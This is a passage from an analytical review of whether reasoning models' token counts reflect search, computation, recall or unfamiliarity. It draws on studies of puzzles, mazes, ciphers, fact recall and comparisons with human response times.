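- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more tokens and made more mistakes. Near the size where accuracy fell almost to zero, they began to write less, although they were mostly well below the 64,000-token limit. Token use fell most steeply in o3-mini and least steeply in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

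Token counts fell on the larger puzzles even though those puzzles needed more steps, so a token count doesn't always measure the work a problem requires. Once a model no longer solves the puzzle, its token count shows only how long it continued before it stopped. The rise on smaller puzzles is more informative, but the models may have either searched more or written out longer solutions. The instructions make the second explanation more likely, because they required a complete list of moves whenever the models explored a solution in the trace.

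### A long answer may need no search

The Tower of Hanoi shows how far solution length can differ from search depth. To move *N* disks, a solver moves the top *N* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *N* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the number of moves in the shortest solution, then:

*M*(*N*) = 2·*M*(*N* − 1) + 1 = 2^*N* − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least seven moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten, but the solver never has to choose between possible moves. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The direction depends only on whether the number of disks is odd or even.

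A model that followed this rule and wrote ten tokens per move would write 70 tokens for three disks, 2,550 for eight and 10,230 for ten. The count roughly doubles with each disk, as it might in a search, although the model never looks more than one move ahead. A model that recited a memorised list of moves would produce the same curve. We therefore can't tell from the token count whether a model searched, followed a rule or recalled the moves.

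Blocks World is different because the best first move may depend on what happens several moves later. One of the study's examples has room for three stacks. The first has A at the bottom and B on top, the second has C with D on top, and the third space is empty. The goal is a single stack in the first space with D at the bottom, then B, C and A.

The solver has to clear the first space for D, so B has to move. Putting B on top of D leads to a plan of seven moves: B onto D, A into the empty space, B onto A, and then D, B, C and A in turn onto the goal stack. This first move looks worse than putting B in the empty space, because it covers D, the first block the solver needs. But if B goes in the empty space, A has to go on top of B or D, where it gets in the way, and the shortest plan takes eight moves. To find the seven-move plan, a solver has to compare sequences several moves long.

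No known fast method finds the shortest plan for every Blocks World problem, but fast methods can find a reasonably short one. A model therefore has to search only if it tries to find the shortest plan. Shojaee and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, and their larger puzzles all followed the same pattern of interleaved blocks, so a model could have solved them by following a rule instead of searching.

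### Do the criticisms hold?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments tested output limits and faulty puzzles more than reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues replied to their critics in a revised version of their paper. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

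Lawsen was right that some of the river crossings were impossible. A boat that holds three can't take six or more pairs across without breaking the rules, and the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out. But the impossible cases don't explain why the models also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The criticism about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a list of moves fits within 64,000 tokens for 12 disks but not for 13, and the revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list takes at most about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models stop early by choice, and quoted one model's output, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This can't be the whole explanation, because with eight disks the models typically made a wrong move by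 about the 50th of the 255.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks and then fell, although a solver following the simple rule would do the same work for each move. The model may have been working through the recursive method, which has one level for every disk, again at each request.

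The sudden collapse in accuracy could also come from a small, steady rate of error. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8% and 1,023 moves in about 0.003%. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they made it always pick its most likely token. That rules out random token choices as the cause, but the model can still make mistakes without them.

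Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the test included only a few trials. Listing the moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. But the program is a standard textbook exercise and is the same for any number of disks, so the models could have recalled it. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point about such algorithms, and they tested whether models could carry out the steps. Their models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when given the algorithm.

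Finally, Lawsen objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and that the original Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest plan while the scoring accepted any valid one. Both points are fair. The revised paper no longer asks for the shortest plan, and Shojaee and colleagues say they use size mainly to compare versions of the same puzzle. But size is still a poor measure of difficulty for the Tower of Hanoi, where adding disks makes the answer longer without requiring a deeper search.

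### River crossings separate search from length

The repeated river crossings are the best evidence that token counts can follow search. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four without using many more tokens than it did for small groups. The solution takes 197 trips but follows a simple pattern. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across. Everyone stays with their own agent, so no trip can break the rules.

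The model used the most tokens, and failed most often, when four or five pairs had to cross in a boat for three. This boat can't hold two pairs, so the simple rule no longer works, and most sequences of trips soon leave an actor with the wrong agent. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, but the solver has to look ahead to find that solution. The model therefore used more tokens on an 11-trip solution than on one of nearly 200 trips, the opposite of what we would expect if token use depended on answer length.

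The model may instead have written more on the puzzle with five pairs because it had no solution to recall. The classic version, with three pairs and a boat that holds two, may have appeared much more often in its training data. The averages also include failed attempts, which were most common on the hardest puzzles.

### Token counts in planning benchmarks

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models on Tents, a logic puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid. The number of tokens in correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rose roughly linearly with the number of squares. No model solved a grid of more than 100 squares. Around that size, o3-mini's token count peaked and then fell, but the other models' counts did not peak.

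A known method solves Tents in time proportional to the size of the grid, so if a model worked through the puzzle by deduction, its token count should rise linearly with grid size. But the token counts included the answer, a completed grid, which also takes more tokens to write out when the grid is larger. At its high effort setting, o3-mini's token count rose more steeply with size, and it used more tokens even on small puzzles that it could already solve at a lower setting. The extra tokens per square therefore can't be a measure of the steps that each square requires.

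PlanBench, a widely used test of planning, covers too narrow a range of problem sizes to give a useful cost profile. Most of its 600 Blocks World problems, described in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), have a shortest plan of eight steps or fewer, and none has more than five blocks. Five blocks give only about 251,000 pairs of start and goal, so a large model could store a plan for every pair. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) used these problems to test o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) reports that o1's success rate on problems with 6–20 blocks was a quarter of its rate on problems with 3–5.

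Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to changing the amount of search. The researchers had o1 write a general strategy for Blocks World and gave it to a smaller model, o1-mini. With the strategy, o1-mini used on average about 2,000 (30%) fewer reasoning tokens per problem. The problems were the same, so answer length is unlikely to explain much of the reduction. The strategy may have replaced some of the search, but it could also have reduced repetition and checking.

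Later models can handle much larger problems. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocks World problems with more than 100 goal blocks, which it often solved with the shortest possible plan. They also cite a 2025 study in which leading models solved problems with up to 477 blocks. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found was therefore specific to the models they tested.

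Most of the problems in this study still needed little search. Each tower contained at most one goal block, so uncovering one never affected another. If *d* is the number of blocks on top of a goal block and *g* is the number of goal blocks, the shortest plan has this many actions:

(2 × the sum of every *d*) + 2(*g* − 1)

Removing a block and adding one to the new tower each take two actions. For three goal blocks with four, two and five blocks on top, the shortest plan has 2 × 11 + 2 × 2 = 26 actions. A solver can produce it without comparing plans, by clearing each goal block and then stacking the goal blocks in order. In one set of problems, the towers were up to 1,000 blocks high, which made the plan longer without adding choices. The model still had to work out which blocks were in which tower, because the problem listed them in scrambled order.

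In another version, each tower contained two goal blocks, so the order in which the model cleared them mattered. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems in both versions, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The plans that worked were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues concluded from the traces that the model was simulating a procedure step by step. The results suggest this procedure worked well when the parts of the problem were independent, but when they weren't, the model didn't search widely enough to find the best plan.

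### Which studies vary the search?

| Study | What changes | Length of the answer | Search depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russek and colleagues, chess | Benefit of computation | Always one move | Not measured directly |
| Jensen and colleagues, maze | Distance to the goal | One move at a time | Rises with distance |
| Shojaee and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | Number of disks | Doubles with each disk | One move, for a solver who knows the rule |
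| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, river crossing | Number of pairs and size of boat | From a few trips to nearly 200 | Greatest in some of the smaller puzzles |
| Estermann and Wattenhofer, Tents | Size of the grid | Rises with the grid | Little needed, because deduction is enough |
| Bohnet and colleagues, separate goal blocks | Height and number of towers | Rises with both | Little needed, because a fixed procedure is enough |

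The maze study gives fairly direct evidence that people take longer when they have to look further ahead. Among the experiments on reasoning models, only the one with river-crossing puzzles clearly separates search from the length of the answer, and it covered one model and a few configurations. In the others, token counts rise with the size of the puzzle, but they would rise about as much if the model followed a fixed rule. Some researchers have avoided this problem by training small models on the written steps of maze searches, where the researchers know how much search each maze requires.

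## Do tokens follow difficulty or unfamiliarity?

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to write out a maze search before giving the route. The training traces came from the A* search method, so the researchers could compare the number of operations each maze required with the length of the model's trace. The two rose together only on mazes like those in training. The researchers concluded that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs.

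If that holds for reasoning models in general, token counts follow an access variable. Counts might then rise with difficulty only because the harder problems are less familiar.

### Counting the steps of a maze search

A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always explores the one with the lowest score:

*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and *h* is an estimate of the moves from the cell to the goal. Palod and colleagues calculated *h* by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, ignoring walls. This estimate is never too high, so A* always finds a shortest route.

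In one of their examples, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal is at (15, 12), with no walls between them. The neighbouring cell (17, 11) scores 1 + 3 = 4, while (19, 11) scores 1 + 5 = 6, so A* explores (17, 11) first. The trace records a cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* explores it. This search adds 17 cells and explores eight, which makes 25 operations. Each operation takes five tokens, so the trace is 125 tokens long, although the route has only four moves.

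The model learned only from 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, all generated by Wilson's algorithm, so the researchers knew exactly what its training data contained. It solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, and it solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid route.

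A person can easily cross an open grid, but A* can need many operations to do so. In the example above, all eight cells in the rectangle between start and goal had the same score, and A* explored them all. With the start and goal at opposite corners of a 20-by-20 open area, the same procedure would explore 400 cells and need at least 799 operations, or about 4,000 tokens. That is still only an eighth of the tokens the model sometimes wrote.

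### What the correlations leave out

A related paper, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), measured how closely the model's trace lengths followed those of A*. On new Wilson mazes, the ordinary correlation was 0.40, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the lengths, was 0.98. The model therefore almost always wrote longer traces for harder mazes, and a few extremely long traces probably lowered the ordinary correlation. On grids with randomly placed walls, both correlations were 0.02.

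The second result is weaker than it looks because the model solved none of the random-wall grids, and the length of a failed trace means little, as with the largest puzzles in Shojaee and colleagues' study. The model also failed on 95 of the 100 open grids. Neither result shows what trace length depends on when a model can solve an unfamiliar problem.

The result on Wilson mazes is easier to interpret because the test mazes, though all new, came from the same source as the training mazes and so were all about equally familiar. The traces still lengthened with the number of operations, which corresponds to a positive *b* in the cost equation, as expected if the model was computing. When the model found a valid route, 98% of its traces were also valid A* searches throughout, so their length almost had to increase with the number of operations.

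### Recall or a brittle procedure?

Palod and colleagues attribute the match on familiar mazes to "approximate recall". The model can't have recalled whole solutions, because Wilson's algorithm can produce more than 10^100 different mazes on this grid and the model saw only 500,000. A stored trace lists particular cells, so it wouldn't fit a new maze. The model would have to be recalling smaller pieces, which is closer to what Kambhampati, a co-author, means by "approximate retrieval".

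A model can also fail on unfamiliar problems because the procedure it learned works only under certain conditions. In a Wilson maze, exactly one route joins any two open cells, so when a search explores a cell, the only neighbour it has already reached is the one it came from. An open grid contains loops, so a search can reach the same cell from several directions and has to check whether the cell is already on the list. A model that never needed this check may not have learned it. It would then add the same cells repeatedly, which could explain why some traces ran to the limit.

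Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second model on random-wall grids, which can contain loops. They tested both models on five types of maze, 1,000 of each. Only the last two types in the table can have loops.

| Training mazes | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Random-walk caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 80% | 83% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls | 41% | 45% | 20% | 62% | 56% |

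The first model solved slightly more Kruskal mazes than Wilson mazes, although it had never seen a Kruskal maze. Both explanations allow for this because the two kinds look much alike. The models' results on each other's mazes distinguish the explanations better. The first model, trained without loops, failed completely on grids that can contain them, but the model trained on random walls solved 20–45% of the mazes without loops. If success depended only on the distance between the training and test mazes, the two models should have done about equally badly, whereas a missing check would hurt only the first model.

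Another experiment supports Palod and colleagues' view that closeness to the training data matters. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range, 35% of those needing 3,500–4,000 tokens, and 16% of those needing 4,000–4,500. It also solved 73% of mazes needing fewer than 1,000 tokens. If the chance of error at each step had been constant, the model would have solved about 48% of the longest mazes and about 92% of the shortest. It therefore did worse than expected on searches both shorter and longer than those in training. This isn't evidence that the model retrieved stored answers, because how well a model carries out a procedure can also depend on the lengths it practised.

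A brittle procedure explains the traces better than recall does. But the model may not have used its trace to find the route, since models trained on irrelevant traces solved about as many mazes.

### Learning by imitation

The maze models learned by imitating correct traces, without the reinforcement learning used to train most reasoning models. Imitation teaches a model to predict the next token of a search that is going well. After a mistake, the model may be in a position that no training trace contained, and training has not taught it to recover or give up. Reinforcement learning gives no reward to a trace that runs to the limit without an answer, so it may teach a model when to stop.

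Valmeekam and colleagues further trained the first model by reinforcement learning on 10,000 Wilson mazes. It then solved 90% of Wilson mazes and 92% of Kruskal mazes, but still none of the random-wall grids. Training on mazes without loops evidently didn't teach the model to handle loops.

Results from larger models suggest that reinforcement learning can make traces respond more to difficulty. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compares a model before and after this stage. On Bridges, an unfamiliar logic puzzle, the model's average reasoning depth rose from 13.6 to 19.4, and depth increased more steeply with task complexity after reinforcement learning than after imitation. However, the reinforcement learning stage also used harder puzzles, and the model's correct solutions rose from 185 to 1,181, so the later average probably includes many harder problems.

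Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *m2sv* (2026) describes a test in which models match maps to street-level photographs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on the examples that took people longer. Small Qwen models that had extra training on the task wrote traces of nearly constant length, whether or not that training included reinforcement learning. They were also more accurate than before the training, so a model can get better at a task while its token count becomes less informative about difficulty.

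### The same steps on a less familiar task

A more direct way to study familiarity is to vary it while keeping the procedure the same. Soon after OpenAI released a preview of o1, McCoy, Yao and colleagues compared common and rare versions of five tasks (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12 is rare, but the same general method decodes both.

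The model used far more tokens for the shift of 12, although it was about equally accurate on both. It also used far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, with accuracies of 99.9% and 100%. Familiarity made almost no difference to token counts on the other three pairs, which involved sorting, Pig Latin and a linear function.

The model may need more steps to decode a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, so the cipher result doesn't clearly show token counts following an access variable while the number of steps stays the same. If the model has memorised which letter stands for which under a shift of 13, it can look up each letter. Under a shift of 12 it may have to count through the alphabet, as people do when they first meet alphabet arithmetic. Similarly, a model that reads words as tokens may know a word's first letter but have to spell the word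 out to find the second. In both cases, the extra tokens might come from computation the model does when recall fails. McCoy and colleagues couldn't check this because OpenAI reported the length of o1's traces but hid the text.

They also varied how probable the right answer was as text. With the same cipher, one message might decode to an ordinary sentence and another to an unlikely string of words. The model tended to use more tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks tested, including reversing a list of words. A model can't have stored the reversal of every possible list, so it was probably computing at least part of the answer. Its token count still depended on familiarity, perhaps because it predicted the rest of a likely sentence after a few words or rechecked improbable answers. A positive *c* in the cost equation is therefore compatible with computation as well as retrieval.

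Later work on ciphers has measured accuracy rather than token counts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that uses examples of a task to generate written instructions for it. The instructions improved accuracy more on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low effort. The larger improvement on rare shifts suggests that part of the difficulty is probably in carrying out the procedure.

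### Nine hundred tokens for 2 + 3

Reasoning models can also write long responses to problems that are easy and familiar. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3. The model reached the answer within 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total, working through 13 solutions. It counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

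Neither difficulty nor unfamiliarity explains a trace like this. It would come mostly under *a* in the cost equation, except that the model repeated itself more on easier problems. It averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the easier levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the harder levels. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern.

Total token counts still rose with difficulty, because solutions to harder problems were longer. On a set of elementary school problems, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote about 742 tokens and 3.5 solutions per problem, or roughly 210 tokens per solution. On MATH-500, it wrote about 2,408 tokens and 3.2 solutions per problem, or roughly 750 tokens per solution. Because the model wrote slightly more solutions per problem on the easier set, total tokens rose by a slightly smaller factor than tokens per solution.

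Counting only the tokens before the first correct answer would remove much of this repetition. When the models found the right answer, it was in the first solution more than 92% of the time, and that solution usually took up less than 60% of the tokens. But this count would still include any introductory text that a model might write before stating an answer it recalled immediately.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) offers an explanation for long traces on easy problems. When training favours attempts that score above the average for the same problem, as DeepSeek's did, problems that the model always solves don't directly change it. Yet answers to such problems still grew longer during training. According to the paper, this happens because the model learns from hard problems to use words that introduce further reasoning. It then uses these words on easy problems too, where each one tends to lead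 to more text.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) extended the study of long traces on simple questions beyond mathematics to other subjects and levels of difficulty. A general habit of writing long traces makes it hard to compare two models by their token counts, since one may have learned to write more about everything.

### Long traces for remembered facts

Questions about single facts show most clearly that token counts can vary with a model's access to the answer. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) collected 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five models about each one eight times in both Arabic and English. They classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

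On the Arabic questions, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B wrote about twice as many reasoning tokens for unknown facts as for known ones, while Qwen3.6 wrote about the same number for both. Each question asked for a single fact, so the number of derivation steps probably doesn't explain the difference. When Aijaz and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B, the model mainly took longer to reach the same wrong answers.

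Most of the long traces on unknown facts ended in failure, as with the unsolved mazes. The models may never have stored these facts, in which case the extra tokens measure an unsuccessful search of memory rather than slow recall. A researcher who saw only the token counts might easily conclude that the models were working on a harder problem.

Extra text can also lead to successful recall. Calderon and colleagues studied facts that models couldn't recall directly. With a reasoning trace, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored, but at most 20% of those they hadn't. The models could have inferred some of the answers. For example, a model might guess that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk because it knows that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there. Inference could also work better for stored facts, since a model that has stored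 one fact about a band has probably stored others. But recall is the simpler explanation for most of the gains, because the questions needed no derivation and the gains depended so heavily on whether the facts were stored.

Gekhman and colleagues give an example in which recall looks like counting. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without a reasoning trace. With a trace, it listed the kings in order and got the right answer. A model that recites a stored list this way retrieves every name from memory, but its token count will rise steadily with the king's position in the list. The task is therefore a mix of retrieval and computation, like reciting the alphabet to find the letter after Q.

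Traces for recall can be much shorter than those for mathematics. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 94 tokens per trace on factual questions, yet the traces raised its score on a trivia test from 45% to 60%. After training aimed at recall, the average rose to 107 tokens, and the right answer often appeared earlier in the trace. A trace of several thousand tokens is therefore unlikely to be ordinary factual recall, although length alone can't rule it out, given the 901 tokens spent on 2 + 3.

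### Larger problems are often rarer

Longer problems may also be rarer in a model's training data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity in these studies. School arithmetic has the same problem, because children practise larger sums less often. Comparing cipher shifts of 12 and 13 avoids it, because the shifts differ in familiarity while the problem stays the same size. Open grids reverse the usual pattern, because they can be easy but unfamiliar.

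To measure the effect of the number of steps, researchers need the opposite comparison, in which that number varies and familiarity stays the same. The new Wilson mazes provide this for a small model whose training data is fully known. Companies rarely publish the training data of large reasoning models, so researchers must use problems that are almost certainly new at every size. He and colleagues' random series of rotations meet this condition, but a useful profile of token counts would need a model that can solve more of them than the Qwen3 models could.

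## What does the match with human response times show?

Another way to interpret a model's token counts is to compare them with people's response times on the same problems. The human-model cost correlation is the correlation between the two across problems. If it is high, the model tends to write more on problems that take people longer.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation for DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies it to a new grid. The researchers counted tokens rather than seconds because the time a model takes depends more on its hardware than on its effort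 (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between response times and token counts within a task, so response times accounted for roughly a third of the variance in token counts. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average response time and average token count was 0.97.

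The match within tasks doesn't depend entirely on training in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model on which DeepSeek built R1, gave a correlation of 0.44. Some of R1's match came from problem length, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate. Controlling for prompt length reduced R1's correlation to 0.43. This control may remove too much, because adding three numbers takes both more text and more steps than adding two.

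### Seven averages

The correlation of 0.97 is the more striking result, but it is weaker evidence because seven averages are too few to separate the many ways in which the tasks differ. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the tasks were a random sample of reasoning tasks, the true correlation would probably be between about 0.80 and 0.996.

Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. People answer an ARC puzzle by filling in a grid, so their times include many edits as well as thinking, and a model may write out several versions of the grid in its trace. The answer to an arithmetic problem is just a number. Almost any measure of effort would put these tasks in the same order, whether the solver retrieved the answers or computed them.

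The correlation stays high without ARC. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, left it out and found a correlation of about 0.89 across the other six tasks, using two OpenAI models. The most demanding of the six was intuitive reasoning, in which people first have to read a short story, so some of the extra time was probably spent reading.

Averaging also makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single problems. In Davidson's study, 1,854 participants each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. For single decisions, the correlation between response time and token count was 0.15–0.19. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the kinds of offensive language they contained and averaged each group, the correlation rose to 0.85–0.93.

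A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the kind of pair accounts for one-sixth of the variance in both response times and token counts, and that the rest is unrelated noise with five times as much variance. The correlation for single decisions is then:

1 / (1 + 5) = 0.17

Averaging 100 decisions of each kind divides the variance of the noise by 100, so the correlation becomes:

1 / (1 + 5/100) = 0.95

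Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The second shows that people and models slow down on the same kinds of problem, but not that they go through similar steps on any one of them.

### Does the model need its trace?

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the original study, printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody had shown that the tokens helped the model solve the tasks. They changed the length of the traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition they removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six.

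This is a serious objection to treating token counts as a measure of necessary computation. If a model answers equally well without a trace, it doesn't need the trace. It might recall the answer or work it out in a single pass. Either way, the model could have left out the tokens whose number correlates with people's response times.

Longer traces also failed to raise accuracy, but this is less telling because the reasoning models already solved every arithmetic problem in the data. An adult who took twice as long as usual over 27 + 15 would be no more likely to get it right, but the usual time could still reflect the steps of the calculation. On a harder task, Arthur (2026) found in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* that more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems.

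Vankov and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b wrote about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add one-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. They suggested that the correlations come from training data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions. A model could have learned from such data how much to write for each kind of problem, without needing the extra text to solve it.

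De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that token counts reflect what makes a sum difficult. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. Hu and Wang, citing the reply, describe the long traces that models write for sums such as 2 + 2 as a floor effect, meaning that a model writes a certain minimum even when there is almost nothing to work out.

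Hu and Wang made the same four comparisons with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, using sums in both digits and words. The harder version had the higher average token count in all 16 cases at both the low and medium effort settings, and in 15 of 16 at the high setting. This is compatible with Vankov and colleagues' result, because a difference can be small but still consistent in direction. Agreement across the three settings adds little evidence, since they produced almost the same token counts in arithmetic.

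The sums that need a carry are the most informative, because a carry makes a problem harder without making it longer to write out, while extra digits or numbers do both. For example, 27 + 15 and 21 + 13 are equally long, but only the first needs a carry. People took reliably longer on sums with a carry when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model's token counts showed the same pattern. The smaller model's counts matched it less well, so the evidence from carries comes largely from one model. This evidence suggests that the larger model's token counts depend on more than the length of the problem, but not that the model needed the extra tokens to carry.

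The training-data explanation is hard to rule out. Davidson points out that many reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, so they don't only copy the lengths of worked solutions. The judgements about offensive posts had no correct answers to reward or memorise, yet all six models wrote more when both posts contained the same offensive term. The increase ranged from 51% to 306%, while people took 31% longer. But Davidson acknowledges that the models may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons. The shared term could be enough to trigger that habit, since a reader can notice it without weighing anything else in the posts.

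### Can an unfaithful trace have an informative length?

Yueqing Hu's letter raised a different concern, that a trace may not represent the computation behind the answer. Each token influences the ones that follow, so the text could help a model reach an answer without describing how it got there. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) notes in discussing the letter that training may also reward features of the trace itself. A model could then keep writing after further text had stopped improving its answer.

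De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can account for the cost of human thinking even if the trace isn't faithful. People's descriptions of their own reasoning also aren't fully reliable, as Siegler found with children's counting, but a wrong description doesn't make a response time meaningless. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in language.

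The reply defends the correlation well, but it doesn't fully justify inferring computation from it. A token count measures only the text, so if the real computation happens elsewhere, the inference also requires evidence that the amount of text rises with the amount of computation. A correlation with human response times can't provide that evidence, because those times contain no information about what happens inside the model.

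Hu and Wang argue that their arithmetic results limit how unfaithful the traces can be. If the text were only a performance, they reason, its length should depend on crude cues such as the length of the problem, not on the difference between a carry in digits and a carry in words. But a model trained on enough worked solutions might have learned to vary the length of its text with that difference too.

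### A bird and a car

Marin Dujmović's letter questioned whether similar behaviour implies a similar mechanism by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel farther, so their journey times would correlate across a set of routes, even though a bird moves by flapping its wings and a car by burning fuel.

De Varda and colleagues answered that they were reporting an empirical regularity that deserved an explanation, not claiming that people and models use the same algorithm. Hu and Wang describe this as a claim at the rational level. A rational account explains how much effort a problem is worth, given the solver's goals and limits, while an algorithmic account explains which steps the solver takes. Two quite different systems could learn to work harder on problems where extra effort tends to help, as chess players do when they think longer over positions where the best move is uncertain.

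The distinction makes the study's main finding easier to accept but less useful for telling retrieval from computation, because whether a solver recalls an answer or works it out is a question about the algorithm. De Varda and colleagues place the match at the rational level, so they also give up any claim that it demonstrates strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense.

Vankov and colleagues use Centaur as an example of how a match can mislead. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and its developers presented it as a guide for theories of the mind. When other researchers tested its memory, it repeated 256 digits perfectly, far more than an ordinary person can hold in mind. Its predictions of human behaviour had not revealed that it lacked this limit.

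### A setting that barely changed the traces

If token counts match response times only because of how much a model happens to write, changing that amount might disrupt the match. Hu and Wang tested this by running the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. They correlated log token count with people's log response time on each of the six tasks.

All the correlations were positive, from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one, and they changed very little between settings. The statistical test of whether the setting mattered was inconclusive. With only 12 pairs of correlations for each comparison, the data were a little over twice as likely if the setting made no difference as if it did.

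The stability of the correlations proves little, because the effort setting hardly changed the traces. In arithmetic, the average token count was almost the same at high and low effort, and the changes on the other tasks were small compared with the differences between tasks. A correlation can't change much if the numbers that go into it stay the same. Hu and Wang make this point when they describe their check on the setting, but later treat the stability as evidence that the match holds under intervention.

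Even a large change might have left the correlations intact. If high effort had multiplied every token count by *k*, each logarithm would have become:

log(*k* × tokens) = log *k* + log tokens

Adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect a correlation. A setting would disturb the match only if it lengthened some traces proportionally more than others.

The effort setting's weak effect also matters for Vankov and colleagues' experiment, which used the same larger model. If low, medium and high effort produce similar traces, we should expect equal accuracy at those settings, and the condition with no trace is the informative one.

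Hu and Wang conclude that the model learned in training how much to write on each problem, and that the effort setting only puts an upper limit on it. They compare this to a practised skill, citing Logan's theory, in which practice replaces computation with memory. That complicates the use of token counts as evidence of computation. A model could have learned to compute more on harder problems, or just to write more on problems that look hard.

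### Choosing the best explanation

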